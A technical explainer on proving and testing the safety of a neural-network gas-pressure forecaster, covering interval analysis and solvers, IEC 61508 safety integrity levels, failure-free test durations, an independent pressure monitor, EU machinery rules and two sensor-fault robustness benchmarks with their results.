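A property can be local or global. A local property covers inputs close to one test input, such as all windows whose readings differ by at most 0.02 bar from those recorded at 6 a.m. on 10 January. A proof for the 6 a.m. window doesn't extend to the 7 a.m. window. A global property covers all possible inputs. ISO/IEC considers global properties easier to define where inputs have a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions. Gas readings have a clear meaning, so the company could require the forecast to exceed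 5 bar whenever the pressure at the critical point has been above 4.9 bar and rising for ten minutes. Proving this property for 1,800 inputs would be much harder than stating it.

### A proof worked by hand

A very small network is enough to show how a method can fail to prove a true property. It has two inputs, x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, and two internal units that use ReLU, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

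h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 1.5

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0.5

output = 0.6 × h1 − 0.4 × h2 = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

Each input may be wrong by up to 0.1, so x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The output must stay within 0.15 of 0.7, or between 0.55 and 0.85.

Interval analysis calculates a lowest and a highest value at each step. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x1 − x2 between 0.3 and 0.7. All these values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower bound on the output combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, which gives 0.6 × 1.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.50. The upper bound combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, giving 0.6 × 1.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.90. This range exceeds the limits on both sides, so interval analysis cannot prove that the network meets the requirement.

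The requirement is nevertheless true. Since both units stay positive, the formula simplifies to

output = 0.6 × (x1 + x2) − 0.4 × (x1 − x2) = 0.2 × x1 + x2.

The exact minimum is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.58 and the exact maximum is 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.6 = 0.82. Both are within the limits.

Interval analysis gives a wider range because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. Its minimum of 0.50 requires x1 to be 0.9 in the first unit and 1.1 in the second, but x1 cannot have two values at once. The result is still safe to use. The calculated range always contains the exact one, so the method never proves a false statement, though the extra width may prevent it from proving a true one.

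Different limits lead to all three possible results:

| Permitted deviation from 0.7 | Is the requirement true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | Interval analysis proves it |
| 0.15 | Yes | Interval analysis is inconclusive |
| 0.10 | No | Counterexample: x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.6 give 0.82 |

One remedy is to divide the region. If the analyst cuts the range of x1 into four equal strips and repeats the calculation for each, the four results together run from 0.56 to 0.84, which proves the limit of 0.15. Four calculations were enough because the analyst had to divide only one input. Cutting each of the gas forecaster's 1,800 inputs in half would produce 2 to the power of 1,800 regions, a number with 542 digits.

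An analyst can also look for the largest region in which a requirement holds. In this network, an error of e in both inputs changes the output by at most 1.2 × e as long as both units stay positive. The limit of 0.15 therefore holds for input errors up to 0.125. Interval analysis gives a bound of 2 × e, so it can prove the limit only for errors up to 0.075.

### Solvers, abstract interpretation and reachability analysis

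A solver searches for an input that violates the requirement. Each ReLU unit either passes its value on or returns 0, so two units give four cases, and in each case the network is a linear formula. In the example, three cases are impossible because both units are always positive. In the remaining case, the solver finds no input that gives an output below 0.55 or above 0.85, which proves that none exists. The number of cases doubles with each unit whose sign is uncertain. With 50 such units there are over a quadrillion cases, and a solver has to rule out most of them in large groups to finish in a reasonable time.

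Abstract interpretation replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it, then passes this shape through the network layer by layer. Interval analysis is its simplest form. More complex shapes account for the fact that h1 and h2 both depend on x1, so they give narrower ranges but take longer to calculate.

Reachability analysis calculates the range of states a system can reach over time. Suppose the gas pressure is between 3.95 and 4.05 bar and can change by at most 0.03 bar a minute. After 30 minutes it can be no higher than 4.05 + 30 × 0.03 = 4.95 bar, so it stays below the limit of 5 bar whatever the forecaster does. After 32 minutes the upper bound is 5.01 bar. To prove that the pressure still stays below the limit, the analyst has to include the forecaster, the valves and how the gas network responds to each pressure reduction. Any imprecision in one step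 carries over to the next, so the calculated range can become too wide to be useful.

This property is closest to the gas company's goal because it concerns the pressure in the pipes rather than the forecast. But the proof holds only for the mathematical model of the pipe network. If a real valve closes more slowly than in the model, the pressure may exceed 5 bar despite the proof.

### How well proofs suit forecasting

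Proofs work best for small errors with a known bound. If the manufacturer guarantees each pressure sensor to within 0.02 bar, the gas company can try to prove that no combination of errors within this limit moves the forecast by more than 0.1 bar. Such a proof would also cover an intruder who alters all the pressure readings at once, each by less than 0.02 bar.

The proof does not extend to a sensor that sticks for an hour. If the sensor shows 4.1 bar while the pressure rises to 5.3, its reading is wrong by 1.2 bar, 60 times the error that the proof covers. The company could enlarge the region to 1.2 bar for all pressure sensors, but the region would then also contain real rises in pressure. A forecaster that remained stable throughout it would miss the events it is meant to predict.

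A proof of stability also does not show that a forecast is accurate. If the forecast for an undisturbed window is 0.4 bar too low, the proof shows only that the forecast stays within 0.1 bar of that wrong value when sensor errors are small. Part 2 acknowledges that a stability criterion relies on existing knowledge of the expected output. The company does not have this knowledge for the demand of a new power station.

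Windmann and colleagues argue that formal verification is poorly suited to conditions in industrial plants. The difficulties with stuck sensors and new customers support their argument, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with large networks. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC assigns formal methods to locally varying conditions and statistical methods to exploring the inputs more widely.

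The objection is weaker where an engineer can describe the fault with a few numbers. Suppose the two inputs of the small network are successive readings from one sensor, and a calibration error shifts both by the same unknown amount d, between −0.1 and 0.1. The difference x1 − x2 is then always 0.5, because d cancels out, and h1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The output ranges from 0.58 to 0.82, so interval analysis now proves that the limit of 0.15 holds without dividing the region. This works because the analyst described how the sensor fails instead of letting each reading vary independently. An engineer can describe a slow drift at an unknown but limited rate in a similar way.

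Testing a forecaster against a stuck sensor may not need a proof, because a computer can run every possible case. If one of 20 sensors freezes at some point within a 90-minute window and stays frozen, there are 89 possible moments for each sensor, or 1,780 variants of the window in total. The result is complete for that window and that type of fault, but it doesn't cover the next window or two sensors that stick at different times.

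Verification may therefore be more useful for the parts around the neural network than for the network itself. For example, the backup formula that takes over when the inputs look wrong might use only three or four readings, so a solver could check every permitted combination. It would either prove that the formula never sets the pressure above a safe value or return readings for which it does.

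## Functional safety standards and the limits of testing

Gas networks and chemical plants had automatic protection against excess pressure long before anyone proposed using neural networks for it. Functional safety, the discipline behind this protection, aims to make protective systems work correctly when they are needed. Unlike the AI Act, it sets numerical limits, and it has an established certification system.

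A typical protective system has three parts that together perform one safety function. In an example from the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024), sensors measure the pressure in a vessel, a programmable safety controller determines whether action is needed, and a valve shuts off the flow.

### Safety integrity levels

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which dates from 1998 and had its second edition in 2010. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, calls it the manufacturers' standard because companies use it to develop and certify products. Plant owners and engineering companies follow its counterpart for process plants, IEC 61511, when they combine certified products into a working system. Independent companies, such as the German TÜV group, issue the certificates. IEC 61508 is not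 harmonised under any EU directive (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025), so a certificate does not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

Both standards use four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is the strictest. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail. For a function needed less than once a year, the limit is a probability of failure each time it is needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, the limit is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

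| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Average time between failures at the upper limit | Probability of failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

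The gas company decided it could accept one missed pressure rise in 50 years. This is one in 438,000 hours, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls within SIL 1. The target covers the complete function, from the sensor to the valve, so the forecaster's failures can account for only part of this rate.

Hardware fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, but it contains mistakes that cause the same failure whenever the same conditions return, and component failure rates do not capture these. IEC 61508 therefore sets rules for developing software in addition to target failure rates, and the rules are stricter at higher SILs. At SIL 3 and 4, for example, it highly recommends systematic checks of the error-prone parts of a programming language.

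A neural network's errors are of this second kind. If the gas forecaster makes an error on a certain window of readings, it will make the same error whenever it receives that window. But its developers did not write the rule that causes the error, so a reviewer cannot find that rule by reading the code.

### What IEC 61508 states about AI

Accounts differ on whether the 2010 edition permits AI. Lundteigen says it does not. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1, and AI is "not recommended" at higher levels. The difference is small in practice, because a developer who uses a technique that is not recommended has to justify it to the assessor.

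Lundteigen names four properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software and explains why AI has difficulty with each:

- A correct specification: training data specify a model's behaviour only implicitly.
- Freedom from design faults: nobody can review a trained model line by line.
- Simplicity: engineers must understand a safety function well enough to verify it fully.
- Predictability: a model trained on incomplete data may react unexpectedly, and its performance may decline over time.

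Engineers once had similar doubts about programmable controllers. Until the 1980s, protective systems used electromechanical relays, and many specialists objected that software was harder to understand and could hide faults for years. The industry responded with better development methods, which led to IEC 61508. AI may follow the same path, but those methods relied on a written specification and reviewable code. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments where AI lacks these.

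The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably be more open to AI. BSI published a draft scope under which the standard applies on its own to "class I" algorithms and together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to "class II" algorithms. According to IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and the edition is still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

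### Classes of AI technology and levels of use

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by whether developers can show that the technology has the necessary safety properties and by how closely the AI is involved in a safety function.

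Technology belongs to class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II those standards are not enough, but additional methods can supply the missing evidence. In class III no known methods can supply it. One product may contain technology from several classes. The software libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

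The second question leads to six levels of use. The examples from a gas network are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A forecast closes the safety valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide automatically | A model checks the safety sensors for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the shutdown logic |
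| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A forecaster lowers the pressure early, so the safety valve has to close less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | A model plans maintenance visits on a separate computer |

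For class I, existing methods suffice at every level. For class II, the developer must add requirements at levels A1 to C, and for class III the report offers no solution at those levels. At level D the class does not matter, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Models that continue to learn during operation are acceptable only at level D.

The result for level C still applies to a forecaster that a company has moved out of the safety system if the forecaster changes how often the safety valve has to act. A class III model used this way remains outside the known methods.

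The gas forecaster's class depends partly on the company's evidence. If the company can describe the faults its model must withstand and convincingly test the model against them, it has an argument for class II. Robustness tests therefore help determine the class, as well as checking the model after it is classified. TR 5469 does not specify how many tests are enough.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. The requirements project began in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Until the series is finished, the new edition of IEC 61508 will refer developers of class II systems to requirements that are not yet final.

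### How long a failure-free test must last

A company might try to avoid these difficulties by running its forecaster until the results alone are sufficient evidence. A short calculation shows how long that would take.

Assume that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. The longer a test runs without a failure, the less compatible it is with a high rate. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5 percent:

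e^(−λn) = 0.05

λn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/n

After n failure-free hours, the company can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of tests of that length would finish without a failure.

If the gas forecaster runs for a 90-day winter, or 2,160 hours, without a dangerous failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/2,160 per hour, or one failure in 720 hours. The test therefore rules out only rates above about one failure a month. To show a rate below one in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, the company needs about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one installation.

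Some functions are better tested in separate trials than by the hour. If a function fails with probability p in each independent trial, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01, the result is 298.1, so the company needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Level | Failure-free operation needed to show the hourly limit | Failure-free trials needed to show the limit per demand |
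|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 34 years | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 340 years | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 3,400 years | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 34,000 years | 29,956 |

With one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which lengthens the test from 340 years to 540. Updating the model also restarts the count, unless the company can show that the old results still apply.

Running the forecaster in 100 similar networks would cut the testing time from 340 years to 3.4. But all 100 copies share the same weaknesses, and if none of the networks has a new power station, the test gives no information about that case. The formula also assumes that conditions during the test match those in later use, so it no longer applies after a distribution shift, however long the test ran.

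A computer can simulate 2,995 stuck-sensor cases in an afternoon, but they count as independent trials only if they come from sufficiently different situations. A thousand overlapping windows from the same cold night are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The number of pressure episodes in the company's records therefore limits testing more than computing time does.

Engineers can show that a conventional protective system meets SIL 3 without testing it for 3,400 years. They combine the known failure rates of its sensors and valves, add redundancy, and verify its simple logic. They cannot do this for a neural network with 1,800 inputs because it does not divide into parts with known failure rates.

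### A simple monitor beside the forecaster

The usual approach is to keep the AI model out of the certified protective function, or to put a simple, verified monitor beside it that can force the plant into a safe state. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the classification and certification company DNV, argues for this in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026). If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and chooses a dangerous course, the rest of the system must notice the error and intervene. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the German research institute developed for Hitachi to let manufacturers integrate AI-based control into industrial robots.

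In the gas network, the architecture could have two separate paths to the pressure regulator. On the first path, the forecasting model sends the regulator a lower setting when it predicts a pressure above 5 bar. A limiter passes on only settings between 3.5 and 4.2 bar, so the model cannot cut the pressure to almost nothing.

In the second path, which doesn't use the forecast, three additional pressure sensors at the critical point feed a safety controller. If at least two of them read 4.8 bar or more, the controller disconnects the forecaster, moves the regulator to a fixed setting of 3.8 bar and alerts an operator. The forecaster cannot send commands to this controller or change its limit. If the controller loses power, a spring moves the regulator to the same fixed setting.

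The limit of 4.8 bar follows from how fast the pressure can rise and how quickly the regulator can stop it. Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.03 bar a minute, the regulator takes five minutes to stop a rise, and each sensor is accurate to within 0.02 bar. The controller must then act by the time the sensor reading reaches 5 − 5 × 0.03 − 0.02 = 4.83 bar.

Engineers can verify this logic completely. Each sensor is either above or below the limit, so there are only eight combinations, and the controller must act in four of them. The forecaster can stay as complex as before because the safety argument no longer depends on it.

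This arrangement is a backup or fail-safe plan of the kind Article 15(4) of the AI Act mentions, and 4.8 bar is an example of the "predetermined boundaries" in Recital 75. A limit on demand could trigger the same fallback earlier and would be simple to verify, but a second neural network that judges whether conditions look unusual would need its own safety argument.

A forecaster can remain in level C even after a monitor is added. Suppose that without the forecaster the pressure would rise dangerously twice a year, and that the company accepts one uncontrolled rise in 1,000 years. A monitor that has to handle every rise may fail once in 2,000 demands. If the forecaster prevented 99 percent of the rises, the monitor would face only 20 demands in 1,000 years and could fail once in 20. The company may use this easier target only if it can prove the 99 percent, which requires the test that the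 monitor was meant to make unnecessary. It is safer to design the monitor as if the forecaster did not exist.

### Self-evolving safety functions in machinery

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and already contains rules for AI in safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) emphasises that the existing safety requirements continue to apply in full until the Commission adds the AI Act's requirements to the Regulation.

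Annex III of the Regulation covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep available for a year.

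The manufacturer must set the limits of every control system's safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a press could learn to adjust its speed, but not to shorten the distance at which it stops for a hand. A fixed monitor is a natural way to meet this requirement, although the Regulation does not prescribe one.

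Annex I also requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and perform a safety function, and for such systems built into a machine. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a network trained once and then frozen does not evolve. The reference to machine learning could support the opposite reading, since the network's behaviour came from training.

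### Whether a monitor makes robustness tests unnecessary

The argument for dropping the robustness tests is that the monitor works the same way whether the forecast is wrong because of a stuck sensor, a new power station or a programming mistake. A robustness test covers only the disturbances that somebody thought of. If the monitor is independent and reacts in time, a bad forecast costs money and reduces comfort but does not burst a pipe, and the company can certify the protective function with methods that the industry has used for decades.

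This argument holds only if the regulator can stop a rise quickly enough. If it needed 30 minutes instead of five, the monitor would have to act at 5 − 30 × 0.03 − 0.02 = 4.08 bar. The pressure reaches 4.3 bar even on a calm day, so the monitor would intervene constantly. Such a network would need a forecast for its protection, because a simple limit on the measured pressure would not work.

Safety also depends on the monitor's own sensors. If the controller and the forecaster shared a sensor, a reading stuck at 4.1 bar would give both the wrong pressure. For this reason, a rule published on the Czech product information site nlfnorm.cz requires the protective system's sensors to be independent of process control. The rule cites the ISO 13577 series on industrial furnaces.

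Three separate sensors provide less protection if a single fault can affect them all. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being stuck when the pressure rises. If they fail independently, at least two are stuck in about 0.03 percent of cases. But if one fault in ten affects all three at once, such as ice blocking a shared pipe, the figure quadruples to about 0.12 percent. The monitor therefore needs fault tests too, though far fewer than the forecaster.

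False alarms are the next difficulty. The controller checks the pressure every minute, or 525,600 times a year, so a false alarm in one check out of 100,000 would cause about five unnecessary interventions a year. Each moves the network to 3.8 bar, which may put out burners at its far end on a very cold night. Operators who see many false alarms may also be tempted to raise the limit or switch the monitor off. A ship in a narrow channel or a hospital's power supply may have no state that is safe in all conditions, in which case a forced shutdown replaces one danger with another.

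How often the monitor has to act depends on how many rises the forecaster misses. If there are two rises a year and the forecaster misses 1 percent of them, the monitor acts once in 50 years on average. If a stuck sensor goes unnoticed and the forecaster misses half of them, the monitor acts once a year on average. The company can learn how a stuck sensor affects the forecaster only from a robustness test. The AI Act may require such a test anyway, because the forecaster still has a protective purpose.

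With a sound monitor, however, the company no longer has to show that dangerous forecasting errors occur less than once in a million hours. It might instead require that the monitor intervene less than once a year. Three years without an intervention would demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence. The company can then inject sensor faults in tests to find out which failures would push the forecaster beyond that limit.

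## Two benchmarks that inject sensor faults into forecasting models

Testing which sensor failures a forecaster can tolerate requires a list of faults, a rule for setting their strength and a way to summarise the results. Two public benchmarks provide these for industrial forecasting. A group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg published the first in 2025 and the second, SensorFault-Bench, in May 2026 with partners that include the engineering company ABB. The two benchmarks inject similar faults but score the models differently, and the choice of score often determines which model ranks best.

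### The ten disturbances of the 2025 benchmark

Windmann and colleagues alter recorded test data in ten ways, one at a time.

| Disturbance | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant offset to the readings |
| DyingSignal | Shrinks the signal by a factor below 1 |
| Noise | Adds random errors |
| FlatSensor | Holds a sensor at one value for a time |
| MissingData | Removes a segment of the record |
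| FasterSampling | Speeds up the sampling for a time, then holds the reading until the clocks agree again |
| SlowerSampling | Slows down the sampling until the clocks agree again |
| Outlier | Inserts one extreme reading |
| WrongDiscreteValue | Puts a sensor with fixed states, such as a valve indicator, into an invalid state |
| OscillatingSensor | Makes such a sensor jump between two valid states |

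Each disturbance affects 10 percent of the sensors, which would be two of the 20 in the gas network. Windmann and colleagues first standardise the data by subtracting each sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its readings usually stray from that average. A fault of a given size is then roughly comparable between a pressure sensor and a thermometer.

A severity from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the disturbance. At 0 the data stay unchanged, and at 1 the disturbance is as strong as the researchers consider realistic. For noise, the software multiplies a random number by the severity and adds the product to the reading. If the gas pressure has a standard deviation of 0.15 bar, noise of severity 0.5 typically changes the reading by about 0.075 bar.

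### How ten results become one score

For each test window, Windmann and colleagues divide the model's error on clean data by its error with the disturbance. This is the inverse of the degradation ratio, so a ratio of 3 becomes 0.33. They then average these values over all test windows and severities to get a score R for that disturbance.

Suppose noise raises the gas forecaster's error steadily, from its normal level at severity 0 to three times that level at severity 1. The degradation ratio at severity s is then 1 + 2s, and the score is

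R = ∫₀¹ 1/(1 + 2s) ds = ln(3)/2 ≈ 0.55

The overall robustness score is the product of the scores for all disturbances. A value of 1 means that the disturbances did no harm on balance. Windmann and colleagues chose multiplication because a complete failure under one disturbance, with R close to 0, pulls the overall score down. An average would dilute that failure, and using only the lowest score would leave out moderate losses under the other disturbances.

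### Results for nine architectures

Windmann and colleagues compared nine model architectures on six datasets. These were the electricity and transformer records, plus data from a test rig that circulates water, a scaled-down water treatment plant and a German drinking-water supply. They trained more than 10,000 models to find good settings for each of the 54 combinations of architecture and dataset. The table gives averages over the six datasets, in order of test error.

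| Model | Type | Test error (MSE) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.259 | 0.275 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.358 | 0.475 |
| RIMs | Modular recurrent | 0.387 | 0.589 |
| MLP | Simple neural network | 0.392 | 0.458 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.436 | 0.450 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.462 | 0.595 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.502 | 0.641 |
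| Mamba | State-space | 0.718 | 0.519 |

DLinear splits the readings into a trend and a seasonal part and forecasts each with a weighted sum of past values. It had the lowest test error and the lowest robustness score. LSTM, a network that processes the window of past readings step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, had the highest robustness score but almost twice DLinear's test error. Windmann and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks resist faults because they rely more on recent readings, so a fault early in the window does less harm.

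The scores behind these averages vary widely between datasets. The standard deviation across the six datasets is 0.34 for LSTM and 0.25 for DLinear, so the ranking may not hold in a particular plant. The researchers also describe Mamba as poor in both accuracy and robustness. Its accuracy was the worst of the nine models, but its robustness score of 0.519 was the fourth highest.

Missing data did the most harm overall. The two changes in sampling rate had no negative effect on DLinear in the water treatment plant, although outliers and oscillating sensors did considerable damage there. In some cases, removing more data even improved the forecast. Windmann and colleagues attribute this to the periodic behaviour of such plants.

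### Weaknesses of a multiplied score

The product of the scores falls as testers add disturbances, even mild ones. A model that scores 0.95 on every disturbance gets 0.60 overall with ten disturbances and 0.36 with 20, so scores from different test suites are hard to compare. The same problem arises within the 2025 benchmark, because two of its ten disturbances apply only to sensors with fixed states, which many datasets lack. On those datasets, the same model would get 0.66 from the remaining eight disturbances.

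The product also doesn't show whether a model is slightly weak against every type of fault or very weak against one. DLinear's average of 0.275 could come from ten scores of about 0.88, or from nine perfect scores and one of 0.275. A filter for one type of fault could solve most of the problem in the second case but not in the first.

A ratio can also favour a model that is inaccurate even without faults. If a fault doubled DLinear's average error, the error would rise to 0.517, but LSTM's error is already 0.502 with no fault. A company that chose LSTM for its robustness score would accept nearly the same error in normal operation as DLinear would make during such a fault.

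The order of the calculation also matters for rare dangerous events. As written, the formula divides the errors within each window before averaging, so no single window can lower the score by more than its share of the average. Suppose the gas forecaster has a clean error of 0.015 in each of 100 windows. A stuck sensor makes no difference in 99 of them, but in the last the forecast misses a pressure rise by about 1.2 bar, which gives an error of 1.5. The score is (99 × 1 + 0.01)/100 = 0.99, almost perfect. If the tester averages the errors before dividing, the fault-time error is 0.030 and the degradation ratio is 2.

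### Eight scenarios in SensorFault-Bench

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) drops the disturbances for sensors with fixed states and groups the remaining eight into three families. Value faults change the size of the readings, timing faults change when the readings seem to occur, and availability faults remove information. All eight alter only the model's inputs.

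| Family | Scenario | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | An offset of 0.75 standard deviations over the whole window |
| Value | Attenuation | Deviations from the average shrink to 25 percent |
| Value | Noise | Random errors with a standard deviation as large as the sensor's own |
| Value | Spike | One reading per affected sensor jumps by 7.5 standard deviations |
| Timing | TimeStretch | Half the window runs at a fifth of its real speed |
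| Timing | TimeCompress | Half the window runs at ten times its real speed, and the last reading repeats if the data run out |
| Availability | StuckSensor | A sensor repeats one reading for 95 of 96 hours |
| Availability | MissingData | All sensors repeat their last reading for 48 of 96 hours |

For a gas sensor with an average of 4.1 bar and a standard deviation of 0.15 bar, the strongest drift is about 0.11 bar and the strongest spike about 1.1 bar. The strongest attenuation would turn a real pressure of 4.5 bar into a reading of 4.2 bar, because it keeps only a quarter of the rise above the average.

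Severity also determines how many sensors fail, except under MissingData, which affects every sensor. The number rises from one sensor to half of those with continuous readings. In the gas network, that would mean five faulty sensors at severity 0.5 and ten at severity 1.

Windmann and colleagues took the fault types from studies of real sensors but set the limits themselves so that results from different datasets are comparable. Some limits are close to documented values. For example, aerospace studies report sensors that shrink a signal to between 30 and 70 percent of its original size, and the benchmark shrinks signals to as little as 25 percent. The researchers did not estimate how often any fault occurs in practice.

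The stuck-sensor scenario is milder than it looks because the software picks the start of the freeze at random from all positions where it fits into the window. A 48-hour freeze has 48 possible starting points, and only one of them leaves the sensor stuck when the model makes its forecast. Averaged over all severities, this happens in about 5 percent of cases. In the rest, the sensor has recovered and the model receives at least one correct recent reading. A real sensor often stays stuck until somebody repairs it, so the gas company should also test freezes that last to the end of the window.

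### Why the benchmark reports three figures

Windmann and colleagues replaced the single score with the clean error and two figures for the worst scenario:

- The worst-scenario degradation is the highest of the eight degradation ratios. For each scenario, the researchers average the fault-time error over all severities and divide it by the clean error.
- The worst-scenario fault-time error is the MSE in that same scenario. It equals the clean error multiplied by the worst-scenario degradation.

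The degradation measures how sensitive a model is to faults, and the fault-time error measures how wrong its forecasts are during them. A model can have a low fault-time error because it resists faults or because it is very accurate without them, so neither figure can replace the other.

Taking the maximum solves the problem of the growing test suite, because adding a ninth, harmless scenario doesn't change the worst-scenario degradation. The researchers also argue that an average would treat all faults as equally frequent, an assumption for which they have no evidence. But the maximum doesn't distinguish a model with one weakness from a model with eight equally bad ones, so the results for individual scenarios are still necessary.

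The benchmark covers four forecasting tasks. Two require a forecast of a single target six hours ahead, either air pollution at a station in Beijing or the power of a wind turbine. The other two require forecasts of every channel for the next 96 hours. The electricity transformer dataset ETTh1 has seven channels, and the Traffic dataset has 862, one for each road sensor. Each test uses 10,000 randomly drawn windows.

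### The most robust model on ETTh1 is not the best choice

| Model | Clean error | Worst-scenario degradation | Worst-scenario fault-time error | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 1.312 | 0.566 | StuckSensor |
| DLinear | 0.438 | 1.251 | 0.548 | StuckSensor |
| ModernTCN | 0.462 | 1.216 | 0.562 | StuckSensor |
| TSMixer | 0.475 | 1.169 | 0.555 | StuckSensor |
| Chronos-2 | 0.496 | 1.448 | 0.718 | StuckSensor |
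| SeasonalNaive | 0.634 | 1.288 | 0.817 | MissingData |
| GRU | 0.664 | 1.064 | 0.707 | MissingData |

GRU degrades least on ETTh1, so a company that selected a model by degradation alone would choose it, even though it is the least accurate forecaster in the table. In each model's worst scenario, GRU's error rises by 6.4 percent to 0.707, while DLinear's rises by 25 percent to 0.548. Even GRU's clean error of 0.664 is higher than DLinear's worst-scenario error. It is also higher than the clean error of SeasonalNaive, which on this dataset repeats the previous day's readings.

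On the wind turbine data, GRU is a more sensible choice. Its degradation (1.064) and fault-time error (0.368) are both the lowest, and its clean error of 0.346 is close to ModernTCN's 0.336, the lowest. ModernTCN's error rises to 0.397 in its worst scenario. Whether GRU's resistance is worth the small loss of accuracy depends on how often faults occur. If a share p of the operating time has faults this harmful, the average errors are equal when

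0.346 + 0.022p = 0.336 + 0.061p

which gives p ≈ 0.26. By average error, GRU is therefore better only if such faults are present about a quarter of the time. This is a rough comparison, because the worst scenario is drift for GRU and noise for ModernTCN. A safety engineer may still prefer GRU if the errors during faults are the dangerous ones.

DLinear was the least robust of nine models in the 2025 ranking. In the new results, it again degrades most on the Beijing data (1.628), but it degrades least of the seven models on Traffic (1.177), so a published ranking can suggest which models to try but cannot show how a model will perform in a new plant.

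### Chronos-2, a model without plant-specific training

Chronos-2 is a foundation model trained on a large and varied collection of time series, so a user can apply it to new data without further training. This might be useful for a plant with few records of its own.

In SensorFault-Bench, Chronos-2 had either a high clean error or a high degradation on every dataset. Its degradation was the worst of the seven on ETTh1 (1.448) and Traffic (1.911), in both cases because of stuck sensors. It degraded relatively little on the Beijing and wind turbine data, but its clean errors were 0.349 and 0.401, close to the 0.353 and 0.389 from repeating the last reading.

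Windmann and colleagues offer a plausible reason why Chronos-2 handles stuck sensors poorly. A flat line can mean a fault or a stable process, and Chronos-2 must infer which from context, whereas a model trained on the plant's own data has learned how each sensor normally behaves. They have not tested this explanation, and other foundation models may respond differently.

### The worst fault depends on what the model forecasts

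A repeat of the ETTh1 experiment used the same seven inputs but only one target, the transformer's oil temperature. For every architecture, the worst fault was either a stuck sensor or missing data when the model forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead, but either noise or attenuation when it forecast only the oil temperature. Shortening the forecast from 96 hours to six made much less difference to which type of fault was worst.

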